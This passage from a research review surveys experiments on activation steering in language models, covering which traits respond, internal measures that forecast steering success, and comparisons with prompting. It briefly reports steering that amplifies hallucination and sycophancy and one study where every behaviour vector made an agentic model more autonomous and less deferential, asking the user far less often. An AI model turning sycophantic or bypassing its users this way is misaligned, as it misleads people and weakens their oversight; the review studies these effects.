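The 90.8 is also the score after steering, not the improvement over the unsteered model. Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting, and a chat model may already score well on some personality traits before steering. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) finds that openness starts near the top of the scale, leaving little room to raise it.

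Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, measured this starting level for 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points with it. A trait was steerable if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points. It was intractable if it started below 70 and rose by less than 10 points, or if the model would not produce the examples needed to build a vector.

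| Group | Traits | Qwen3 8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour as a clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General style and personality | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Behaviour as a teacher | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Behaviour as an agent | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The counts for gpt-oss-20b leave out one general trait, evil, because the model refused to write the examples for it.

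All nine agent traits, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. A trait that starts at 85 can gain at most 15 points, so small gains don't show that these traits resist steering. Zeng and colleagues steered only upwards, so their experiment doesn't show whether a vector could make either model less resourceful.

The largest gains were on traits that the models normally avoid. Hyperbole gained the most in both models, while hallucination was among the top five in Qwen and sycophancy was among the top five in gpt-oss-20b. Bas and Novak also found hallucination and sycophancy among the easiest behaviours to amplify, and suggested that such failures are something like primitive drives. A simpler explanation is that these behaviours have more room to increase because training has pushed them down to a low starting level.

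The starting level alone predicted the final label for 92.5% of traits in Qwen and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b. This accuracy is partly expected, because the starting level is part of each label's definition. Zeng and colleagues averaged the gain over all the layers they tried, using only the highest steering strength. A trait that responds at only one layer, or peaks at a lower strength, could therefore be labelled intractable.

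The two models differ most on general traits. Personality vectors that worked readily in Qwen had little effect in gpt-oss-20b. This seems at odds with the high agreement between models that Tan and colleagues found, though they measured in logits, where a high starting level matters less. The two models also differ in size, developer and training, and gpt-oss-20b judged its own output as well as Qwen's.

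### Abstract and exact traits

Fan and colleagues tested abstraction directly. Their 150 traits are split evenly into a low level for surface form (emojis, capitals), a middle level for ways of writing (a formal tone, an explicit warning) and a high level for personas, topics and overall framing. They used the same 50 prompts for every trait, and one judging prompt. With mean-difference vectors, the percentages of successful replies were:

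| Model | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 10.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12.2 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 |

Vectors from trained classifiers gave the same order in all three models. Steering succeeded about half as often on surface traits as on the rest, and slightly more often on mid-level traits than on high-level ones. Any benefit from abstraction therefore stops somewhere around the middle level.

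These rates look low because they pool all the strengths. The experiment used 45 strengths for one kind of vector and 18 for the other, and 150 traits × 50 prompts × 63 strengths × 3 models is 1.42 million, the size of the whole dataset. Fan and colleagues left out only the prompt-trait combinations that had succeeded without steering.

Pooling results across strengths understates how well a trait can be steered if it responds at only a few of them. Suppose that one trait succeeds on every prompt but only at 5 of the 45 strengths, and another succeeds on half of the prompts but only at 20 of them. The first has a pooled success rate of 11% and the second 22%. At the best strength for each trait, the first would succeed on every prompt and the second on half. Surface traits may therefore be hard to steer, or they may only need more careful tuning. Fan and colleagues searched for the best strength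 for each prompt, but they used the search to test a predictor of success, not to compare the levels.

The levels differ in how many texts satisfy their traits, as well as in abstraction. Low-level traits, such as replying with exactly three bullet points, replying in exactly four sentences or ending with a fixed phrase, often apply to very few texts. Fan and colleagues deliberately kept some traits that looked impossible so that their predictor would also learn from failures. High-level traits often apply to a great many texts, since a single word may be enough for a reply to count as mentioning cooking or physics.

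Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, separate the subject of a trait from how exactly it is specified. They cover language features, personality and sentiment, and write each aim at three levels. For example, the general aim might be to make the text more redundant. The next level specifies the manner, which is to restate each point in other words. The last requires an exact string, "(i.e.,". There are eight traits for each combination, which makes 72, and the researchers tuned the strength for each trait on separate validation questions. The score is the same kind of harmonic mean as in AXBENCH, but with marks from 0 to 4. Averaged over Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the scores for mean-difference steering and for a plain instruction were:

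| Subject | Method | General aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language features | Steering | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Language features | Prompting | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Personality | Steering | 2.8 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| Personality | Prompting | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Sentiment | Steering | 2.7 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Sentiment | Prompting | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

When traits are specified equally exactly, their subject hardly matters. Steering made text more redundant about as well as it made the model more independent-minded, although redundancy is a surface feature and independence is a matter of personality. Exactness matters a great deal, but only for steering and only in the last step, to the most exact level. Steering worked almost as well for a manner of expression as for a general aim.

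This is the best evidence against the simple claim that abstract traits are easier to steer. It is also a problem for the output-alignment theory, which predicts that a trait with its own vocabulary should be easy to steer. One of the exact traits is including the word "hooray", and it's hard to think of a trait with a more definite vocabulary. The scores for the trait alone were as low as the combined scores, so the model was leaving the word out, not just writing badly.

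The way the vector is built may partly explain this. One word takes up very little of an answer, so an average over examples might mostly reflect other differences between the texts. Xu and colleagues also tried vectors trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which raised the average for exact wording to 1.3. So at least some of these traits have usable directions that the mean difference does not find.

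Rarity could be another reason. Unsteered models almost never wrote the required strings, but they already showed the general aims to some extent. Under Bigelow and colleagues' theory, a rarer trait needs stronger steering, and the text may become incoherent before the trait appears. Since the exact traits are also the rarest, this experiment can't separate the effect of exactness from the effect of rarity.

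### Formatting traits

The results conflict most clearly on formatting. Bas and Novak found that steering worked well for double spacing but often did worse than prompting for capital letters. Fan and colleagues found that steering had low success on surface traits as a group. Yet *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) ranks bullets and emphasis in capitals among the ten most steerable style traits in both a Qwen and a Llama model.

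The rest of that ranking isn't ordered by how abstract the traits are either. Step-by-step writing, rhetorical questions, and formal and informal tone are also in the top ten for both models. Tweet style, rhyme, screenplay, question-and-answer format, conditional expressions and the third person are in the bottom ten for both. These failures come from every level of Fan and colleagues' scheme, which classes rhyme as low-level, question-and-answer format and conditional reasoning as middle-level, and tweet style as high-level.

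Differences in how exact the traits are explain part of the conflict. Using capitals for emphasis takes only a few capitalised words, while a reply in capitals requires every letter to be a capital. Similarly, a steady push towards bullets produces a list, but it doesn't make the model stop at three because the push stays the same after the third bullet. Adding the same amount of a vector at every token therefore suits traits that come in degrees.

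Rhyme and screenplay may also be difficult because they require distant parts of the text to fit together. A line rhymes only in relation to an earlier line, while a sentence can be formal on its own. The third person is a counterexample, because a writer can apply it one sentence at a time, yet it came near the bottom in both models.

Some of the variation also depends on the model. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* reports that steering for emoji use worked very well in Qwen but not in Llama, and that the reverse was true for onomatopoeia. When steering failed, Qwen more often became incoherent, while Llama more often didn't show the trait at all. By the earlier account of strength, this would mean that steering was past its most effective strength for many traits in Qwen but had not reached it in Llama.

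Each team classified its own traits, and the classifications disagree. Bas and Novak place personas such as pirates and athletes near the bottom of their scale of abstraction, while Fan and colleagues place personas such as lawyers and teachers at the top of theirs. The low steering score for archetypes therefore supports the claim that abstract traits are easier to steer on the first scale, but counts against it on the second. Exactness fits the results better than abstraction does, but this explanation came after the results were known. A proper test would have people rate the exactness of each trait without knowing how well it had responded to steering.

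### Traits that move together

Most of these experiments score only the trait that the researchers set out to change. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, however, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered each of 67 assistant behaviours, from writing tests for code to showing empathy, and scored every reply for all 67. They steered Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and used a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, to score the replies.

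Steering worked for 52, 52 and 47 of the behaviours respectively. It counted as working if the vector shifted its own trait in the intended direction by a statistically significant amount on at least one of six sets of prompts, and caused no significant shift in the wrong direction on any of them. The first condition is easy to meet because the shift can be small. The second is strict, since a vector that worked on five sets would fail if it caused a significant shift in the wrong direction on the sixth, even if its average effect was good.

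Ong and colleagues list the failures only for Gemma 3 4B. The 15 behaviours that failed there were:

- considering alternative hypotheses, flagging ambiguity, restraint about causal claims, and combining several sources
- checking that an answer is complete, correcting one's own mistakes, and giving complete guidance on what to do next
- obeying constraints, obeying a requested format, being creative within constraints, and imitating a style
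- adapting to a learner's feedback, teaching through questions, taking ownership of a customer's problem, and withholding dangerous detail

For Gemma 3 12B, they report excluding one trait, the tendency to verify an answer, because they found no usable range of steering strengths for it. The trait passed in the other two models.

Several of the traits that failed depend on what the user asks for. A request for a table and a request for a 50-word limit call for different words, so the output-alignment theory predicts these failures. But following a code specification exactly and adapting to a named audience also depend on the request, and both passed. Guiding a learner with hints passed too, while teaching through questions failed, although the two are nearly the same. Since such similar traits had different results, the exact list of failures shouldn't carry much weight.

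To measure side effects, Ong and colleagues built a table with a row for each steered trait and a column for each scored trait. An entry comes from steering trait i at five strengths, scoring trait j, and fitting a straight line to the scores for each prompt:

effect of i on j = average slope over 96 prompts × width of the usable range of strengths

Suppose steering for initiative raises the score for offering examples by 10 points per unit of strength, and the text stays sound over a strength range of 0.08. The entry is then 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 points on a four-point scale.

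Between 33% and 50% of the off-diagonal entries were significant, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered trait. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for a random direction. The effects between two traits were often asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering for thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering for disclosure of uncertainty made it less thorough.

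The size of a side effect depended more on which trait was affected than on which trait was steered. The affected trait explained 45%, 34% and 49% of the variation in the three models, while the steered trait explained 8%, 15% and 5%. Some traits seem to shift under almost any steering, perhaps because the model expresses them easily or because the judge's scale leaves them plenty of room to move. Such a trait would also tend to respond to its own vector, so successful steering would reveal little about how accurately the vector represents it.

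About 64% of the variation in the table also lay along a single axis, along which replies became either more elaborate, with more initiative, examples and explanation, or terser and punchier. Length alone doesn't explain this, since it accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects. The judge also hadn't simply treated the 67 traits as one, because the largest shared pattern in unsteered replies explained only about 10% of the variation. But roughly half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after Ong and colleagues removed the axis.

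A vector for initiative might therefore pass the test by making replies more elaborate in general. If several of the 52 successes work this way, they partly reflect the same effect, and averaging over traits would wrongly count them as separate evidence.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes a more extreme case. It tests vectors for autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk-taking and deference in a model whose tools include one for asking the user a question. All five vectors, including the one for deference, mainly made the model more autonomous and less deferential. Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls were questions to the user. With the deference vector, that share fell to 16%, and most calls became web searches.

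## Measurements inside the model that forecast success

Researchers usually find out whether a trait responds to steering by trying it. Some have instead tried to predict whether steering will work from the model's activations, which takes much less computation. These predictions also test the theories more directly than success rates do, because the linearity and output alignment theories each imply that a particular measurement should correlate with success.

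### Directional agreement and separability

If linearity matters, a single vector should work best on traits whose example pairs all differ in the same direction. Directional agreement measures this. It is the average cosine between the steering vector v and the difference d within each pair:

agreement = average of (d·v) / (|d| × |v|)

In the earlier example, the pairs differed by (1, 6) and (5, 2), and v was (3, 4). Their cosines with v are 0.89 and 0.85, so the agreement is 0.87.

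Separability is about overlap. One takes each activation's component along v and computes the discriminability index:

d′ = gap between the two averages / √(average of the two variances)

In the same example, the activations with the trait lie at 8.0 and 7.6 along v, and those without it at 2.6 and 3.0. The gap between the two averages is 5 and the spread on each side is 0.2, so d′ is 25. If the spread were 5, the same gap would give a d′ of only 1. With bell-shaped distributions, an activation with the trait would lie further along v than one without it only 76% of the time.

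Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested both measures in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 of the multiple-choice datasets that Tan and colleagues had used. They built each vector from 250 pairs and tried it on 500 other questions. The share of questions on which the vector pushed the wrong way ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Datasets with higher agreement or higher separability had larger average effects and fewer such questions, and all of these rank correlations were statistically significant. The two measures also correlate with each other, so they are not independent evidence.

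In Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a typical difference d was about twice as long as the steering vector v in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. Averaging vectors that point in different directions shortens the result. If all the differences have the same length L, their average cosine with v is |v| / L, which is roughly 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 for the least. Even in the most steerable datasets, then, the pairs are far from sharing a single direction.

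Braun and colleagues mostly added each vector at a strength of 1 and at its natural length, so a dataset with low agreement got a shorter vector and a weaker push. Part of the link between agreement and average effect could therefore come from strength alone. But agreement also predicted the share of questions pushed the wrong way, which is a fairer measure because halving a small push should halve its effect on each question without reversing any of them.

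The thesis also checks whether questions in the difficult datasets need pushes of very different sizes, in which case no single strength would work well for all of them. Relative to their average, the lengths of the differences varied about as much in steerable datasets as in unsteerable ones. This suggests that inconsistent directions contribute more to the difficulty than inconsistent lengths do.

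### Changing the examples

Low agreement might come from badly built examples rather than from the trait. To test this, Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven kinds of prompt. Each kind used a different combination of one or more of three ingredients: an answer letter at the end of the question, an instruction for or against the trait, and five worked examples.

Steering vectors from different prompt types for the same dataset had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86, so some were almost unrelated. No prompt type clearly steered better than the rest. All seven raised the trait on average, but each pushed between 29% and 43% of the questions the wrong way. Datasets that were hard to steer with one type tended to be hard with another, with correlations across datasets above 0.8 for many pairs of types. The types agreed much less on individual questions, and some had opposite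 patterns of success.

This is good evidence that the format of the examples doesn't make a dataset difficult. The cause could still be either the trait or the questions, because the seven types reused the same questions.

In the same comparison, adding the same two opposing instructions to every pair raised directional agreement but did not improve steering. For most datasets, a vector from ten pairs then had a cosine above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs. This is probably because the difference between the two instructions was present in every subtraction, whatever the question was. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing traits whose examples have the same format, but raising it by changing the format may not improve steering.

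### The conflict over separation

Bas and Novak also compared separation with steering success and found almost no correlation (r = −0.045). If the comparison covered all 50 of their traits, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a strong relationship is unlikely for the measure they used.

That measure is the raw difference between the activations with and without the trait, though their paper describes it inconsistently. Braun and colleagues divide the difference by the spread to get d′. If two traits both have a difference of 5, but one has a spread of 0.2 and the other a spread of 5, their raw measures are the same and their d′ values are 25 and 1. The raw measure can't distinguish a trait whose examples form two tight clusters from one whose examples overlap almost completely.

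This may not be the whole explanation. Measured along the steering vector, the raw gap between the averages is the vector's length, and Braun's more steerable datasets had longer vectors, so a raw gap would probably have predicted success in that experiment too. The two studies also measured success differently. Braun and colleagues used the change in logits between two answers, while Bas and Novak used a judge's score after steering, which partly reflects how much of the trait was present before steering. The two results are compatible, but they don't show that separability predicts success in free text. Computing d′ for the 50 traits and comparing it with the improvement over the unsteered model would be a better test.

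Separability also has to be measured along the steering vector. In the thesis, fitted directions separate the two groups almost perfectly even in the least steerable datasets. This is expected because they were fitted to 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, where some direction will separate almost any two groups that size.

Billa makes a related argument from trained classifiers, which were more than 93% accurate at identifying prompts with the target answer at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, including early layers where steering had no effect. That accuracy is less impressive than it looks because only 10 of 433 prompts in one of the sets had the target answer, so labelling every prompt negative would have been 98% accurate on that set.

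### Linear accessibility

Billa's own predictor comes from the output-alignment theory. Linear accessibility is the share of prompts for which the logit lens gives the correct answer at a particular layer:

A(layer) = prompts whose correct token has the highest logit under the lens / all prompts

It needs no training and only one pass through the model per prompt. A trait's peak accessibility is its highest value at any layer.

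The lens misses information that is present in another form, so Billa also trains a small neural network to adjust the activation before the readout. Together, the two measurements show which of the theory's three cases applies: the answer can be recovered by neither method, by the network only, or by both. A mean-difference vector should work only in the last case.

These differences can also appear between layers of a single model. When Gemma 2 2B had to continue sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", the network recovered over 90% of the answers by layer 5, while the lens recovered none until layer 18. Steering had no effect at layer 13 but worked at layer 24.

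The trained network is the weaker of the two instruments, because it can learn the answers during its own training. On questions about capitals, continents and languages, it scored 100%, although the model answered only 60% of them correctly. A high score from the network therefore doesn't prove that the model represented the answer.

To compare concepts, Billa wrote 25 sets of prompts, each with two possible one-word answers, such as Europe and Asia or solid and liquid. The sets had similar templates and about the same number of items per answer. Across the 24 sets that could be tested, the correlation between peak accessibility and the largest rise in the target word's probability ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 in five models of up to 8 billion parameters.

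Steering clearly worked for continent in Gemma 2 2B, where peak accessibility was 0.41 and the target's probability rose by 20 percentage points. For parity (whether a number is odd or even), the probability rose by less than one point. Billa's paper reports parity's accessibility inconsistently. Some passages put it below 0.05, which would predict the failure, but the full table lists 0.27. That is higher than the 0.21 for solid and liquid, where the probability rose by 15 points, so if the table is right, the lens does not predict parity's failure. The table also casts doubt on the earlier counterexample of gender, because it lists a rise of 15 points while the discussion reports about one.

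Some of the high correlation comes from concepts with accessibility near zero, which hardly moved. Among concepts above 0.1, the correlation was still between 0.84 and 0.93 in three of the models, but only about 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 2.8B. Those two models had 12 and 9 concepts left, so correlations of that size could easily arise by chance.

The forecasts carry over between models. Accessibility in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters predicted how well steering worked in Llama 3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.85. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that the same traits tend to respond in different models. Researchers could therefore screen traits in a small model to save compute.

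The correlation was only 0.18 and not significant (p = 0.54) across five sets that differed in format, number of possible answers and number of target prompts. That p-value corresponds to about 14 data points rather than five, so the calculation probably included more than one result per set. Even with 14 points, the 95% interval runs from about −0.39 to 0.65. Billa concludes that the differences in format hid the relationship, which is plausible given how well the controlled sets worked. But published studies of traits differ in format at least as much, so a pooled analysis couldn't simply compare accessibility values from different papers.

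The bigger restriction is that every answer has to be a single token, because the lens needs one correct next word. Sycophancy has no such word. Billa suggests averaging over the tokens of a longer answer or adding up the probabilities of all suitable words, but tests neither. For refusal, he replaces accessibility with the separability of the refusal direction. In Llama 3.2 1B, layers with higher separability also showed a larger steering effect (correlation 0.945). This supports using separability to choose which layers to steer. However, the experiment doesn't test accessibility on a behaviour, and it covers only one trait, so it provides no evidence about differences between traits.

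### Why factual answers steer and public figures do not

Billa could steer factual answers, while Bas and Novak found public figures the hardest category, but the two experiments involved different tasks. In one of Billa's demonstrations, a vector pushed Gemma 2 2B towards "Paris" on prompts about London. The model then placed Big Ben in the heart of Paris, which counted as success. The vector had to favour one word whatever the question, and the answer didn't have to be true.

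A model playing Marie Curie, by contrast, needs different words for each question. Billa's result shows that a vector can insert one particular fact. The equivalent for public figures would be a vector that makes the word "Curie" more likely. The result doesn't show that a vector can make a model draw on the right fact each time.

Layer choice may have widened the gap. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 of 32, while Billa found geographical answers most accessible at layer 25 of the same model. Personality traits responded well at layer 15, but that layer may be too early for names and facts. Repeating the public-figure experiment at later layers would show how much of the failure comes from layer choice.

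### Words that become likelier but do not appear

A rise in one word's probability may also have no visible effect on the text. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) show this in *What MoE Routing Controls*. They worked mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer contains 128 small networks called experts and a router sends each token to eight of them. They raised the router's score for the experts that most often process a topic's words, rather than adding a vector to the activations.

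Promoting the experts for money made words about money 3.6 times as likely as promoting random experts did, but the share of such words in the generated text stayed near 1%, no higher than with the random experts. By contrast, when Athmaram and colleagues targeted a format by sending a colon from computer code to the experts for clock times, the share of digits in the output rose from 9% to 79%. Intervening on only the first token raised it to 21%, and intervening on the first four raised it to 60%. They suggest that a digit already in the text makes another digit likely, while a stray word about money doesn't make more such words likely.

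If that is right, self-reinforcement is another property that could make a trait easy to control. It would also help explain why single-token tests and judged replies can disagree. But the evidence comes from one format and one topic, and no one measured how self-reinforcing each trait was before steering it.

Athmaram and colleagues also tested whether simpler properties of words explain which topics respond. Of the nine topics, religion responded most strongly, money came second, and law responded weakly, while medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time didn't respond reliably. Neither the frequency of a topic's words nor the distinctiveness of their embeddings (the vectors that represent individual words) predicted this order, with a correlation of 0.11 for each.

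These null results are weak evidence, because with only nine topics the 95% interval runs from about −0.60 to 0.72. The distinctiveness measure also failed a test specified in advance. Religion and astronomy were expected to score as more distinctive than the generic topics "object" and "action", but both scored lower. Word frequency is a more trustworthy measure, and religion counts against the idea that rare topics respond best or worst, since its words were more common at the start than those of most other topics. It is unknown how far any of this applies to steering vectors, because choosing experts is a different operation from moving an activation.

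### Failures of search

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, question whether many reported failures are real. A weak result at one layer and one strength might mean no useful vector exists, or only that the researcher tried the wrong setting. They argue that a good setting often exists but takes a lot of searching to find.

The experiments steered 20 traits, including hedging, humour and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. A judge scored both the trait and the coherence of the text from 0 to 100. For each trait, an optimiser tried 50 combinations of layer and strength to maximise the average of the two scores, using earlier results to choose the next combination. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, so with nine strengths there were 720 possible combinations.

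Directional agreement helped narrow the search. Robertson and colleagues computed the average cosine between all pairs of differences at the last token of the prompt, then limited the optimiser to the 15 layers with the highest values. The average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best result fell from 13.7 to 8.2, and the best result barely changed. The restriction noticeably worsened results in 8 of the 60 combinations of trait and model, by up to 10.8 points.

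Tuning matters because the best settings differ between traits. In Gemma 3 27B, the best strength ranged from 1.5 to 4.75. The best layer varied less. It was between 28 and 34 for 16 of the 20 traits, and a fixed layer near 30 would have been close to the best for most of them. The best layers were more scattered in Llama 3.3 70B.

These layers also limit what Billa's measure can forecast. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, the best layer for 14 of the 20 traits was between 14 and 17. In the base model, Billa's answers first became accessible somewhere between layers 17 and 22. A layer can therefore be good for changing how a model writes even if no answer is accessible there through the lens, probably because later layers can still turn the change into suitable words.

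The claim about search has the strongest support in Gemma 3 27B, where every trait reached at least 74. A fluent reply with no sign of the trait would score about 50, so this is a real improvement for all 20 traits. But even after search, evil reached only 60 and self-deprecation 63 in Llama 3.3 70B, and they reached 55 and 57 in Gemma 2 2B. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the optimiser chose each setting using the same questions that produced the final score. Poor tuning probably explains some published failures, but large differences between traits remain after tuning.

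### Granularity

To explain what remains, Robertson and colleagues look at how the disagreement between directions is organised. They had the language model GPT-5 write five pairs of opposing prompts for each trait, then combined every pair with the same 100 questions, which gives 500 difference vectors. Two vectors can come from the same question or from different ones. Granularity compares the average cosine within questions with the average over all pairs of vectors:

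granularity = within-question agreement / overall agreement

Here is a small case with two questions and two prompt pairs. In the first row the direction depends on the question, and in the second it depends on the prompts:

| Question 1 | Question 2 | Within-question | Overall | Granularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.36 |
| (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

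Four vectors form six pairs, and in two of them both vectors come from the same question. In the first row, those two pairs have a cosine of 1 and the other four have a cosine of 0.6, so the overall average is (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.6) / 6 = 0.73. Overall agreement is the same in both rows, so only granularity shows whether a trait's direction rotates from one question to the next or its prompts are inconsistent. Better prompts might fix inconsistency, but no single vector can fix a direction that rotates between questions.

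A low granularity does not guarantee that a trait has a stable direction. In Gemma 3 27B, half of the traits had a granularity below 1, which means that vectors from the same question agreed less than vectors in general. These low values may partly reflect inconsistent prompts. A trait whose vectors agree poorly everywhere would also have a granularity near 1, although its average vector would represent none of them well.

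Robertson and colleagues report that granularity correlated at −0.46 with the best result and at 0.44 with the number of trials needed to get close to it (p < 0.001 for both). Traits whose direction changed more with the question therefore tended to reach lower scores and need more trials to tune.

Those p-values overstate the evidence. A correlation of −0.46 has a p-value of 0.0002 if it comes from 60 independent points, but these points come from only 20 traits, each measured in three models. The measurements are similar across models. In the paper, rankings of the traits by how much their direction depends on the question have correlations of 0.62 to 0.87 between models. Averaging each trait over the three models gives 20 points with a correlation of −0.51, and the p-value rises to about 0.02.

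The correlation varies more between models than the pooled figure suggests. Calculated from the paper's tables, it is −0.52 in Gemma 2 2B, −0.46 in Llama 3.3 70B and −0.17 in Gemma 3 27B. One trait, apathy, has a large influence on the Gemma 3 27B figure because it had both low granularity and the lowest score. With ranks instead of raw values, the correlation in that model is −0.38. All three correlations are negative, so the relationship is probably real, but 20 traits are too few to estimate its size with any precision.

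This result still fills a gap in the work of Braun and colleagues, whose vectors differed in length and so pushed some traits harder than others. Robertson and colleagues tuned the strength for each trait, and traits with inconsistent directions still tended to do worse. The linearity theory predicts this pattern, which is hard to explain by strength alone.

Robertson and colleagues also found that, on average, 42% of the variation in direction came from the question, 16% from the choice of prompts, and 42% from particular combinations of the two. Giving less weight to inconsistent prompts, or dropping the worst one, made almost no difference to steering in the eight traits they tried. If the question matters this much, vectors that adapt to the context should help most on high-granularity traits, but they didn't test such vectors.

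### Forecasts from the first few tokens

The measurements above give one forecast per trait or layer. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier, SteerBoost, on their large set of labelled replies to forecast the outcome of each steered reply. They let the steered model write up to six tokens, then run the same tokens through the model without the vector, so any difference in activations must come from steering. SteerBoost uses these differences to predict whether the full reply will be under-steered, successful or over-steered.

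SteerBoost was tested on 30 traits held out of training and scored by macro-F1. For each outcome, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predictions that were right) and recall (the share of real cases it found), and macro-F1 averages this over the three outcomes. If half of the replies had the same outcome, always guessing that outcome would score 0.22. SteerBoost scored about 0.72 for mean-difference vectors and between 0.65 and 0.69 for vectors from trained classifiers.

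SteerBoost recognised over-steering most easily, with a recall of 87% to 93% when traits from training were included. It misclassified 20% to 37% of successes as under-steering. It is therefore least accurate at the boundary between under-steering and success, which matters most to someone looking for the weakest steering that works. Some of its accuracy is also easy to achieve, because the steering strength is one of its inputs and very strong steering usually ruins the text.

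The most useful signals were how closely the steered activations, and the change in them, aligned with the steering vector, while the size of the change mattered less. Over 75% of the classifier's feature importance came from the first two tokens. This fits the digits experiment, in which intervening on a few early tokens was enough to influence much of what followed.

SteerBoost is mainly useful for choosing a steering strength. Fan and colleagues ranked the candidate strengths by their predicted chance of success and generated full replies only for the best ones, stopping when one succeeded. With up to 20 candidates, this found a working strength for about 98% of the prompts on which an exhaustive search did, while generating about 11% as many tokens. Testing every trait fairly would therefore take much less computation. But SteerBoost needs a finished vector and the first words of a steered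 reply, so researchers can't use it to predict in advance which traits are worth steering.

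## Experiments that compare prompting with steering on the same traits

When a steering vector fails to produce a trait, the trait may be hard to control by any method, or it may just be hard to control by steering. Prompting the same model for the same trait helps to distinguish these cases. If a prompt works, as it did for the public figures in Bas and Novak's study, the problem lies with how the model was steered. If both fail, the trait or the model is the more likely cause. The model may lack the necessary knowledge, or its developers may have trained it to avoid the behaviour.

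Tests of prompting and steering aren't always independent. Many researchers build steering vectors from replies the model wrote when instructed to show the trait, so if the model ignores the instruction, the vector is bad too. Zeng and colleagues had no vector for evil in gpt-oss-20b for this reason. Both interventions then appear to fail, although a vector built from text the model didn't write might have worked.

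### Narrow topics

Wu and colleagues built AXBENCH to compare prompting, steering and fine-tuning. They tested 500 topics at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The topics came from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent each activation with a few of many thousands of possible features. A language model had labelled each feature, and the labels tend to describe particular words and subjects, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than broad behaviours.

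Wu and colleagues had a language model write a prompt for each topic, and they tried 14 steering strengths per topic. On the overall score, from 0 to 2, prompting averaged 0.89 and a mean-difference vector averaged 0.24. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, averaged 0.54. It trains one vector both to detect a topic and to steer the model towards it. Prompting scored higher in the larger model (1.07) than in the smaller one (about 0.71), while the mean-difference vector stayed at 0.24.

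The models represented these topics in their activations. Given one text with the topic and one without, the mean-difference vector ranked the text with the topic higher about 94% of the time, slightly more often than a language model asked to judge the texts. A trained classifier detected the topics equally well, but steering with its direction scored only 0.10. The models could also write about the topics when told to, which suggests that the vectors were the weak part.

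Later methods support this. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared them with the original ones at layer 20:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Vector trained on preferred and rejected answers | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Steering at every layer, with a separate strength for each token | 0.87 | 1.12 |
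| Prompting | 0.73 | 1.08 |

The vector in the third row, like the mean-difference vector, is a fixed addition at one layer, but it closes about three-quarters of the gap to prompting in both models. Most of the gap therefore came from how researchers found the mean-difference vector, rather than from a limit on what adding a vector can do.

Xu and colleagues suggest that prompting did so well on AXBENCH because its topics are so specific. This fits their finding that mean-difference steering collapses on exact wording. But specificity can't be the whole explanation, because better vectors nearly matched prompting on equally specific topics. The prompts also had an advantage because they told the model to bring in the topic even where it didn't fit the question, which is close to what the judge rewards.

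*Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses topics from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange to dispute another AXBENCH result, the low score of 0.17 for steering with sparse-autoencoder features. That dispute is about which vector to use. A more serious limitation for understanding differences between traits is that an average over 500 topics doesn't show whether steering and prompting worked poorly on the same topics.

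### What a prompt does to the activations

Heyman and Vandeputte treat prompting as a kind of steering. They take a reply that the model wrote under an instruction, run the same reply through the model without the instruction, and subtract the second set of activations from the first. This gives the vector that the prompt in effect added at each token. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, but when they prompted Llama 3.2 3B to be sycophantic, the prompt's vector was long at some tokens and close to zero at others.

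Their alternative lets the activation determine the strength:

h′ = h + α × max(0, h·w + b) × v

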